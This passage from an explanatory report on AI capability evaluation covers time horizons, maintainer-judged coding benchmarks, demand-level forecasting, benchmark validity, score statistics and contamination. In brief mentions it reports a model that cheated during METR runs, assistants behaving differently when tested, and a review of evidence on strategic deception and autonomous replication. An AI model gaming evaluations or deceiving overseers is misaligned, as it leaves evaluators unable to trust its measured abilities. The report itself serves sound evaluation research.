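In Cognition's figures, SWE-2 beat Fable 5.1 by 73.0% to 67.4% on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, but Fable 5.1 scored twice as high as SWE-2 on Terminal-Bench 4. A single ability θ can't explain both results, because the same model would then lead on both benchmarks. A high index value also doesn't guarantee good results on a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two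 at the top of the ECI, met the group's standard for employees.

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis raises a different objection, which would apply even if there were only one ability. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the steps on the index, as they do with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Lewis argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The index is therefore reliable for ranking models that are far apart, but much less reliable for measuring the rate of progress.

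### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a unit that has meaning outside the test. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete on half of its attempts.

To find it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to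 success against task length, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The formula is an item response theory model that uses human time as the measure of difficulty.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so β × log₂(h/t) must equal ln 4, or 1.39. If β is 0.6, the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than h, or about five times shorter. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. For 99%, the task has to be about 200 times shorter than h, which gives the same system a horizon of three minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring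 it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model (release in 2026) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
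| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon, so the better choice may depend on how often the user can tolerate failure. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

The uncertainty ranges are wide because METR needs many tasks that a system fails in order to locate the 50% point, and strong models fail few of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The task set behind the table, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated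 the rest. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It also declined to endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

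The choice of tasks matters even for models well within the range. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. Its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks than before (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to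 design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI system can work unattended. Systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon can also have a much higher or lower than 50% chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a firm's own staff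 would be.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

METR's software tasks come with full instructions and a program that can mark the answer. Real requests are often vague, and code that passes its tests can still be unusable. Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether the maintainer of an open-source project would accept an AI system's change into the code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers built the tasks for the current version from their own projects. They also wrote the grading criteria, so the scores reflect their judgement without their having to read every answer. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Some criteria cover things that the request leaves out. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of a program when the same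 bug exists in a neighbouring part. A careful programmer would fix both, so a system that fixes only the first loses marks, or scores zero if the criterion is blocking.

The stricter version separates the models much more clearly. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Opus 5.5 had the highest score when Cognition launched version 2.0, but that score does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its changes. A solution that clears the blocking criteria can still lose marks on the others, so the share that clears them is at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

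It helps that experts set the standard, but their expertise is in one kind of work. Maintainers of well-known open-source projects may be stricter about style than a small firm would be, and they don't know the firm's own code, such as its old payment system. Cognition sells coding agents that compete with the ones it ranks, but its own model did poorly, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results.

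### What the results support and what they cost

Suppose the firm from the earlier example is choosing between two coding assistants and has all three results for each. If one assistant scores ten points higher on the ECI and the intervals don't overlap, it is probably better across the kinds of task in the index. The firm can't conclude that it is 7% more capable, or that it is better at payment software. A 50% horizon of ten hours means that the assistant should succeed at about half of self-contained software jobs that would take a skilled newcomer ten hours. For work that nobody will check, the 80% horizon is more relevant. FrontierCode comes closest to measuring what the firm wants to know, since a higher score suggests that reviewers would send back less of the assistant's code, but it doesn't measure how well the assistant does other work. To predict success on one particular repair,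 the firm would need to know what that repair demands and compare those demands with the assistant's separate abilities.

The ECI is the cheapest of the three for anyone who already has the scores. Epoch AI publishes the code, and developers and other testers have already paid for much of the main expense, which is running the benchmarks. A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, plus the cost of timing people. FrontierCode's maintainers each spent over 40 hours on every task, so a hundred tasks would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. Longer tasks raise these costs. To time three people on a job that takes a working week, METR would have to pay for three weeks of skilled work before testing any models.

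## Can success on an unfamiliar task be predicted?

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scores 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but like any average score, this gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest. To forecast whether an assistant will fix a particular bug, a firm has to describe the bug and the assistant in comparable terms.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates the demands of each question on 18 scales and places each model's abilities on the same scales. A separate program then uses the ratings to estimate the chance that a given model will answer a new question correctly. The researchers tested the method on 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

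### How ADeLe rates a question

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. These are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that something similar appeared in the training data, and volume, which is how long the question takes a competent person. For example, ten easy additions marked all-or-nothing are harder to get right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Alongside the 18 scales, ADeLe records the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

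Levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. To make level 3 in logic comparable with level 3 in chemistry, the researchers aimed for a scale on which roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so almost everyone would be able to answer at level 1, one person in a hundred at level 3, and one in ten thousand at level 5. This is a rule of thumb, and they leave proper calibration on people to later work. Their claim that a level-4 question demands twice as much as a level-2 question is therefore much less secure than the claim that it demands more.

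Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that speed, the full set of 289,944 ratings would take at least 2,900 hours, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rating. It received a rubric and a question, reasoned step by step and gave a level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. But all five had worked on the study, and outsiders might read the rubrics differently.

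GPT-4o rated one question, about a 58-year-old man, at level 5 for applied science (the scale that includes medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for working with quantities, and 0 for both spatial reasoning and understanding other minds.

### How it estimates a model's abilities

ADeLe then finds the level at which a model starts to fail on each scale. A wrong answer to the question about the 58-year-old man could reflect poor medical knowledge or poor logic, so ADeLe counts a question towards a scale only if none of the question's other demands is higher. This question therefore counts only towards applied science. For each scale, ADeLe fits an S-shaped curve to the share of questions the model gets right at each level, and takes the model's ability to be roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

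For example, 3,785 of the questions counted towards natural science. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of them right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its average score to below 40% but leave its estimated ability at 4.3, because it would still get the same share right at each level. The estimate also uses no other model's results, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose values can shift when new models are added.

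The ability estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement that the fit assumes success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and gives this assumed point half the total weight. If a model answers many level-5 questions correctly, its estimated ability can exceed 5 and then depends heavily on this assumption. The most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Current models are much stronger, so measuring them would require many more questions at level 5 and above.

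The researchers also estimate the abilities of a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek produced by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They put it at 4.5 for working with quantities, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. The question about the 58-year-old man requires only 2, 3 and 0 on these scales, so success probably depends on whether the model has the medical knowledge. In the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size, and small and distilled models had less of it. If the model gets the question wrong, giving it a medical reference work is more likely to help than giving it longer to think.

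The same comparison works for whole benchmarks. A typical problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 on the three reasoning scales, and the distilled model scores 90.5%. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, the levels are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the same model scores 13.3%. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its ability with quantities dropped from 4.5 to 3, but would fall sharply if that ability dropped to 1.

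### How accurate are the forecasts?

Comparing levels by eye gives a rough expectation. To get a probability, the researchers train an assessor, a separate program that predicts, without running a particular model, whether that model will get a question right. ADeLe's assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first check whether the applied-science level is above 3, then whether the question is multiple choice, and so on. The assessor learns these rules from the model's past successes and failures, with only the 18 levels and the figure for guessing as inputs.

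They compared it with two assessors that work from the wording of the question. One is a random forest that receives an average of numerical codes for the words. The other is a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained further to predict success from the full text. The researchers tested each on questions outside its training data and measured its discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

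| Assessor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's demand levels | 0.84 | 1 point | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Word codes | 0.81 | 3 points | 0.74 | 5 points |
| Further-trained Llama | 0.84 | 4 points | 0.79 | 8 points |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones. On familiar tasks, the two best assessors are equally good at telling successes from failures, though ADeLe's took about four seconds to train for each model and the Llama version took about 300 hours on a graphics chip. An assessor can do well on familiar tasks partly by recognising which task a question belongs to, because some tasks are much harder than others. The results on new tasks are therefore more informative. On those, ADeLe's assessor has a small lead in discrimination and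 a larger one in calibration.

The hardest test withheld whole benchmarks from training. The discrimination score of ADeLe's assessor fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 4 points, while the other two assessors got much worse. A score of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure, the assessor ranks them correctly three times in four. That is better than using the model's average score, which can't separate them. A firm could use such forecasts to send the riskiest jobs to a person, but it would still have to check the rest.

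*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that discrimination on new benchmarks dropped more for reasoning models (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (by 0.01 to 0.06). The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. Both problems can be fixed, but the leading models are now reasoning models, so 0.75 may be optimistic for now.

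Part of the predictive accuracy also has little to do with ability. According to the supplement, an assessor given only a question's atypicality, its volume and how hard it is to guess predicts success fairly well. These features will probably be less useful to the firm, since bug reports aren't multiple-choice.

### Benchmarks that test something other than their label

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its makers intended. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. A benchmark's questions should average at least level 2 on the abilities it is supposed to measure, with a standard deviation of at least one level. They should also average below level 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

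A set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but only its demands for knowledge of the applied and social sciences varied enough to meet the first condition. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time were instead sensitive to everyday knowledge. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but results depended most on whether the model could find the relevant details in a long patient record.

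The second condition is very strict. Hard mathematics problems nearly always require the solver to work out which information matters, so a good mathematics test could fail for that reason alone. The researchers also chose the cut-off values themselves. Failures of the first condition are more serious, because a test can't separate models by the ability it is meant to measure if its questions demand little of that ability or all demand about the same amount.

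Measuring how much reasoning each benchmark requires helps with the dispute over whether language models can reason. The title of one 2022 paper attributes "complex reasoning" to them under the right prompting, while *MathOdyssey* (2025) describes them as incapable of non-trivial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that both sides treat reasoning as something a model either has or lacks, and that their benchmarks differ greatly in how much of it they require. On four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning, the distilled DeepSeek model scores 90.5% (GSM8K), 61.8% (the easy version of OlymMATH), 59.1% (GPQA) and 13.3% (the hard version of OlymMATH). GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH but much more knowledge of natural and applied science, which explains why the model scores slightly lower on it.

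So a researcher can pick a "reasoning" benchmark that supports either view. ADeLe gives a level instead of a yes-or-no answer, which settles the part of the dispute about test scores. But some sceptics mean that models reach right answers by matching patterns they have seen before, and a success rate at each level can't rule that out. The atypicality scale is relevant, although it records GPT-4o's rating of how unusual a question is, made without access to other models' training data.

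### Adding tendencies to the forecast

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues need to know which range of levels suits a new task before they can apply their propensity formula to it. They find this range by adapting ADeLe's method. GPT-4.1 reads a rubric with levels from −3 to +3 and assigns each task a range instead of a single level.

Consider a model that prefers red things to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does, so the range is wider. An unbiased model should succeed every time in both cases, but the basic formula gives lower peaks for narrower ranges. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore rescale the curve so that it always peaks at 1, and make it steeper when the range is narrow:

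a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

Here r is half the width of the range, and a′ replaces a in the formula. In the earlier choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a small chance of $500, the range on the scale of risk aversion runs from −3 to 1, so r is 2, and if a is 1 then a′ is about 1.65. A model at −1, the middle of the range, is certain to choose well. The chance falls to 54% at 1, the upper limit, and to 17% at 2. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve, so one framework can handle both kinds of measurement.

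The experiments covered preference for a colour, attitude to risk, sociability, and readiness to answer without knowing. The researchers pushed models towards one extreme or the other and estimated how far each had moved. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the researchers had held back. But most of these tests were easy three-option questions, written so that ability would hardly matter. The researchers acknowledge that other factors usually far outweigh the effect of a tendency on ordinary benchmarks. Measuring tendencies should therefore improve a forecast most when the work is well within the model's ability, such as deciding whether to ask before deleting a file.

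### Why strong models fail easy questions

Researchers call AI ability "jagged" because a model can solve research-level mathematics and still miscount the mugs in a photograph. ADeLe's profiles describe some of this unevenness, such as strong logic alongside weak medical knowledge. But a model can also succeed on one question and fail on another that is almost identical.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measure this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models on them.

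The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family of questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once in four tries and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of that fall would occur even if errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence that ability is uneven, though it matters greatly for automating jobs with many steps. The types of error are better evidence. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. This suggests that the models often misread the picture,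 which longer reasoning does little to correct.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Because the exam is a collection of known weak spots, it is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often they fail on easy questions in general or in everyday use.

ADeLe could not have predicted most of these errors. Its scales cover only text, so it has no rating for how hard a picture is to read. More scales would solve that but would not help with near-identical questions. Zhou and colleagues note in their supplement that two very similar wordings would typically get the same levels even if the model answers them differently. ADeLe can estimate how often a model will succeed on questions of a certain kind, but it can't identify which wording will cause a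 failure.

### From tested tasks to a new setting

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, raises a more general objection to using test results as forecasts. The argument from a benchmark to a practical decision usually has several steps. A model scores well, so it has a general ability; so a product built on it will do professional work; so the work will be good enough once a person has reviewed it. Each step may have evidence behind it and the whole argument can still fail:

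Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for the inference C, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second. Good evidence for each of two inferences doesn't amount to good evidence for the two combined. For example, the first may be about a bare model answering questions with the relevant law supplied, and the second about memos that lawyers have checked. Both are about "legal work", but the second doesn't start from the result of the first. Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to check, wherever two inferences are joined, whether the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period match. If they don't, the missing step needs evidence.

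Vendors of AI legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented information) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. But Magesh and colleagues (2025) then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

ADeLe partly addresses Reynolds's objection that a shared label such as "legal reasoning" can hide differences between tasks, and that an average can erase differences that matter for later inferences. It describes each question by its demands and keeps the results separate. The tests on withheld benchmarks are also direct evidence that its forecasts carry over to new material, which an average score alone doesn't provide.

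However, the withheld benchmarks resemble the others in most of the ways Reynolds lists. They all went through the same selection, which removed tasks with long answers, tasks with several valid answers, and questions on which two AI graders disagreed. The models answered written questions without tools, and each answer was marked right or wrong. Fixing a bug in a payment program requires searching a large codebase, running tests and satisfying a reviewer. The study does not show that the forecasts hold for that kind of work.

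The firm could test whether the assessor's forecasts carry over to its own repairs. It would write rubrics for the demands that ADeLe doesn't cover, rate 100 past repairs, record the forecasts and then let the assistant attempt the jobs. If the forecasts average 80%, the assistant should complete between about 72 and 88 of the 100 repairs. If it completes 60, the forecasts don't carry over. With a few hundred results of its own, the firm could train an assessor on them directly and would no longer need the benchmarks for this decision.

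## When can a test score be trusted?

Suppose a vendor tells the firm that its coding assistant solved 80% of a set of 500 programming problems. That figure can be misleading even if the vendor is honest. The problems may test something other than programming skill, or the assistant may have scored well by chance. The answers may have been in its training data, or the grading program may have marked some answers incorrectly. The vendor may have used different tools from the ones the firm will use. The assistant may also have behaved differently because it was being tested. Some of these faults raise a score and others lower it, so an evaluator can't correct for all of them by lowering every score by the same amount.

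### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, contrasts naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Someone who knows only that the first three cities are in Europe can answer the second question by elimination. A high multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model can select correct answers, which is weaker evidence of knowledge than producing them.

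*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of how benchmark makers deal with this problem. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, recording what each was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested idea such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

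Some test makers used whatever questions were easy to get, which can distort a score. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on AIME problems may still fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as an example. Its makers presented it as a way to probe reasoning, but a model also has to understand the wording and do the sums. A model that plans the solution correctly but multiplies wrongly gets no credit for the problem. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model submit an expression such as 12 × 37 + 5 and having the grading program calculate it. They also suggest rating how much of each skill every question demands, as ADeLe does. They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics,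 but that its makers should explain better how it relates to logical reasoning. A GSM8K score can therefore be good evidence of a model's ability in school mathematics but poor evidence of its logical reasoning.

The percentages in the review are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

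Validity is harder to establish for behaviour that researchers hope never to see in real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies relevant to loss of control, where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it named (construct validity), whether it covered the whole property (content validity) and whether its results would hold in real use (external validity).

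Six of the properties were rated "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible". No study had high external validity. Tests of situational awareness had a particular weakness, because a model that correctly answers questions about itself may know its own situation or may have memorised text about language models. The rating for situational awareness could also rise to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring, and it fell to "highly implausible" under strict scoring.

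These grades don't show that loss of control is unlikely, because a test with low validity provides little evidence either way and the studies covered only models released up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions.

An evaluator can make a test score more trustworthy by writing down the claim it is meant to support before choosing the tasks, and by separately testing other skills the tasks require, such as reading. The results should also correlate with other tests of the same ability, and less strongly with tests of different abilities.

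### How much of the score is luck?

If the 500 problems are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error gives the typical distance between the assistant's score and the score it would get on the whole pool:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

Here p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, so the vendor's result is compatible with anything from 76.5% to 83.5%. The vendor would need 2,000 problems to halve that margin.

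This margin combines two kinds of luck. The sample may contain unusually easy problems, and the assistant may solve a problem today that it would fail tomorrow. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

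The difference matters when deciding whether to repeat a test. If the assistant attempts each problem K times, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is

SE = √((B + W/K)/n),

where B is the variation in the chance of success from one problem to another, and W is the average variation between attempts at the same problem. Suppose the assistant always solves 70% of the problems, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Then B is 0.11 and W is 0.05. One attempt per problem gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and ten attempts give 1.5. No number of further attempts will bring it much lower, because the choice of problems is still a matter of luck. For benchmark accuracy B drops out, and ten attempts reduce the standard error from 1.0 point to 0.3.

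A vendor could therefore repeat the test until it had a very precise score and still know little more about how its system would perform on other problems. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The publication also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. With data from 22 models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions.

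When two assistants take the same test, only the problems that one solved and the other failed show which is better. Suppose a rival scores 83%, three points more than the first assistant. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If they took the same test, and the rival solved 25 problems that the first assistant failed while the first solved 10 that the rival failed, the standard error is only 1.2 points, and the 95% interval for the rival's lead runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. If the split were 70 to 55, the lead would still be three points, but the interval would include zero. A buyer therefore needs the results for each problem as well as the average scores.

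Related questions make a score less certain than it looks. If the 500 problems come in 100 groups of five, each about one piece of software, an assistant that knows the software will tend to get all five right. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the margin of error grows from 3.5 points to about 6.

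Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of published benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Error bars account only for chance, so a test with 50,000 leaked questions would produce a wrong score with a very narrow margin of error.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. The model writes a fix, and automated tests that it has not seen check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability.

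In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty grading and contamination. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations in the models caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each problem.

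They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description. One repair had originally fixed three separate bugs, but the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

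The 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that o3 had found hard, not to the whole benchmark. But it corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Most of the remaining room for improvement therefore consisted of problems with faulty tests.

A model could still pass some of those tests if it had seen the answers. The presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description did not mention, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the software's later release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six months of progress. Some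 of those successes may have been good guesses, so 6.2 points is only a rough indication of how much contamination inflated the score.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem and test what they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. All three had therefore seen some of the material, but the test did not measure how much this affected their scores. Their ranking could also change if some had seen more of the material than others.

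Tests that reject correct work lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Leaked answers can also hide faulty grading, because a model that has memorised the required function name passes a test that an equally capable model that hasn't seen the answer would fail.

OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead for the time being. Its checks found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. A more thorough remedy is to write new questions and keep them private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind datasets. However, outsiders can't inspect private questions for the kind of faults that OpenAI's engineers found. A simpler check is to write new questions of the same kind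 and see whether the score drops. Bean and colleagues cite such a test on GSM8K, where scores fell significantly.

### Tools, effort and prompting

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that a tester uses to bring out a system's best performance. It can change a score more than a new version of the model does. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one test when it worked alone and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several copies. The previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. Changing the mode therefore raised the score about four times as much as changing the model. A chart comparing GPT-5.5 alone with GPT-5.6 Sol in its multi-copy mode would show a gain of 3.9 points, most of it due to the mode.

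Changes in how a model is tested can cause similar jumps in its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the group significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026, so scores from January and March may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. The required answer format can also affect scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured format, which some models have trouble producing regardless of the task. Allowing a second try after a formatting mistake separates that difficulty from the ability being tested.

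It is easier to show that a system has an ability than that it lacks one, because test results depend on elicitation. If an assistant repairs a difficult fault once, without help or leaked answers and in a way that luck can't explain, it has shown that it can. If it fails, it might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more attempts. Cheng and colleagues' BoxNet results showed that extra attempts alone can greatly improve performance.

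Repeated failure puts only a loose upper limit on a system's chance of success. If a system fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The limit also applies only to the prompt and tools that the tester used. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where the developer wants to conclude that the ability is absent and a determined user may try harder than the tester did.

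Testers can't try every set-up, but they can publish the one they used, including the number of attempts and the cost. They can also increase the effort in steps, and if the score is still rising at the highest level tested, it is a lower bound on what the system can do. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for automated tests, notes that tests of AI agents raise further questions about how to design the scaffold and the closed environment the agent works in.

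### Cheating

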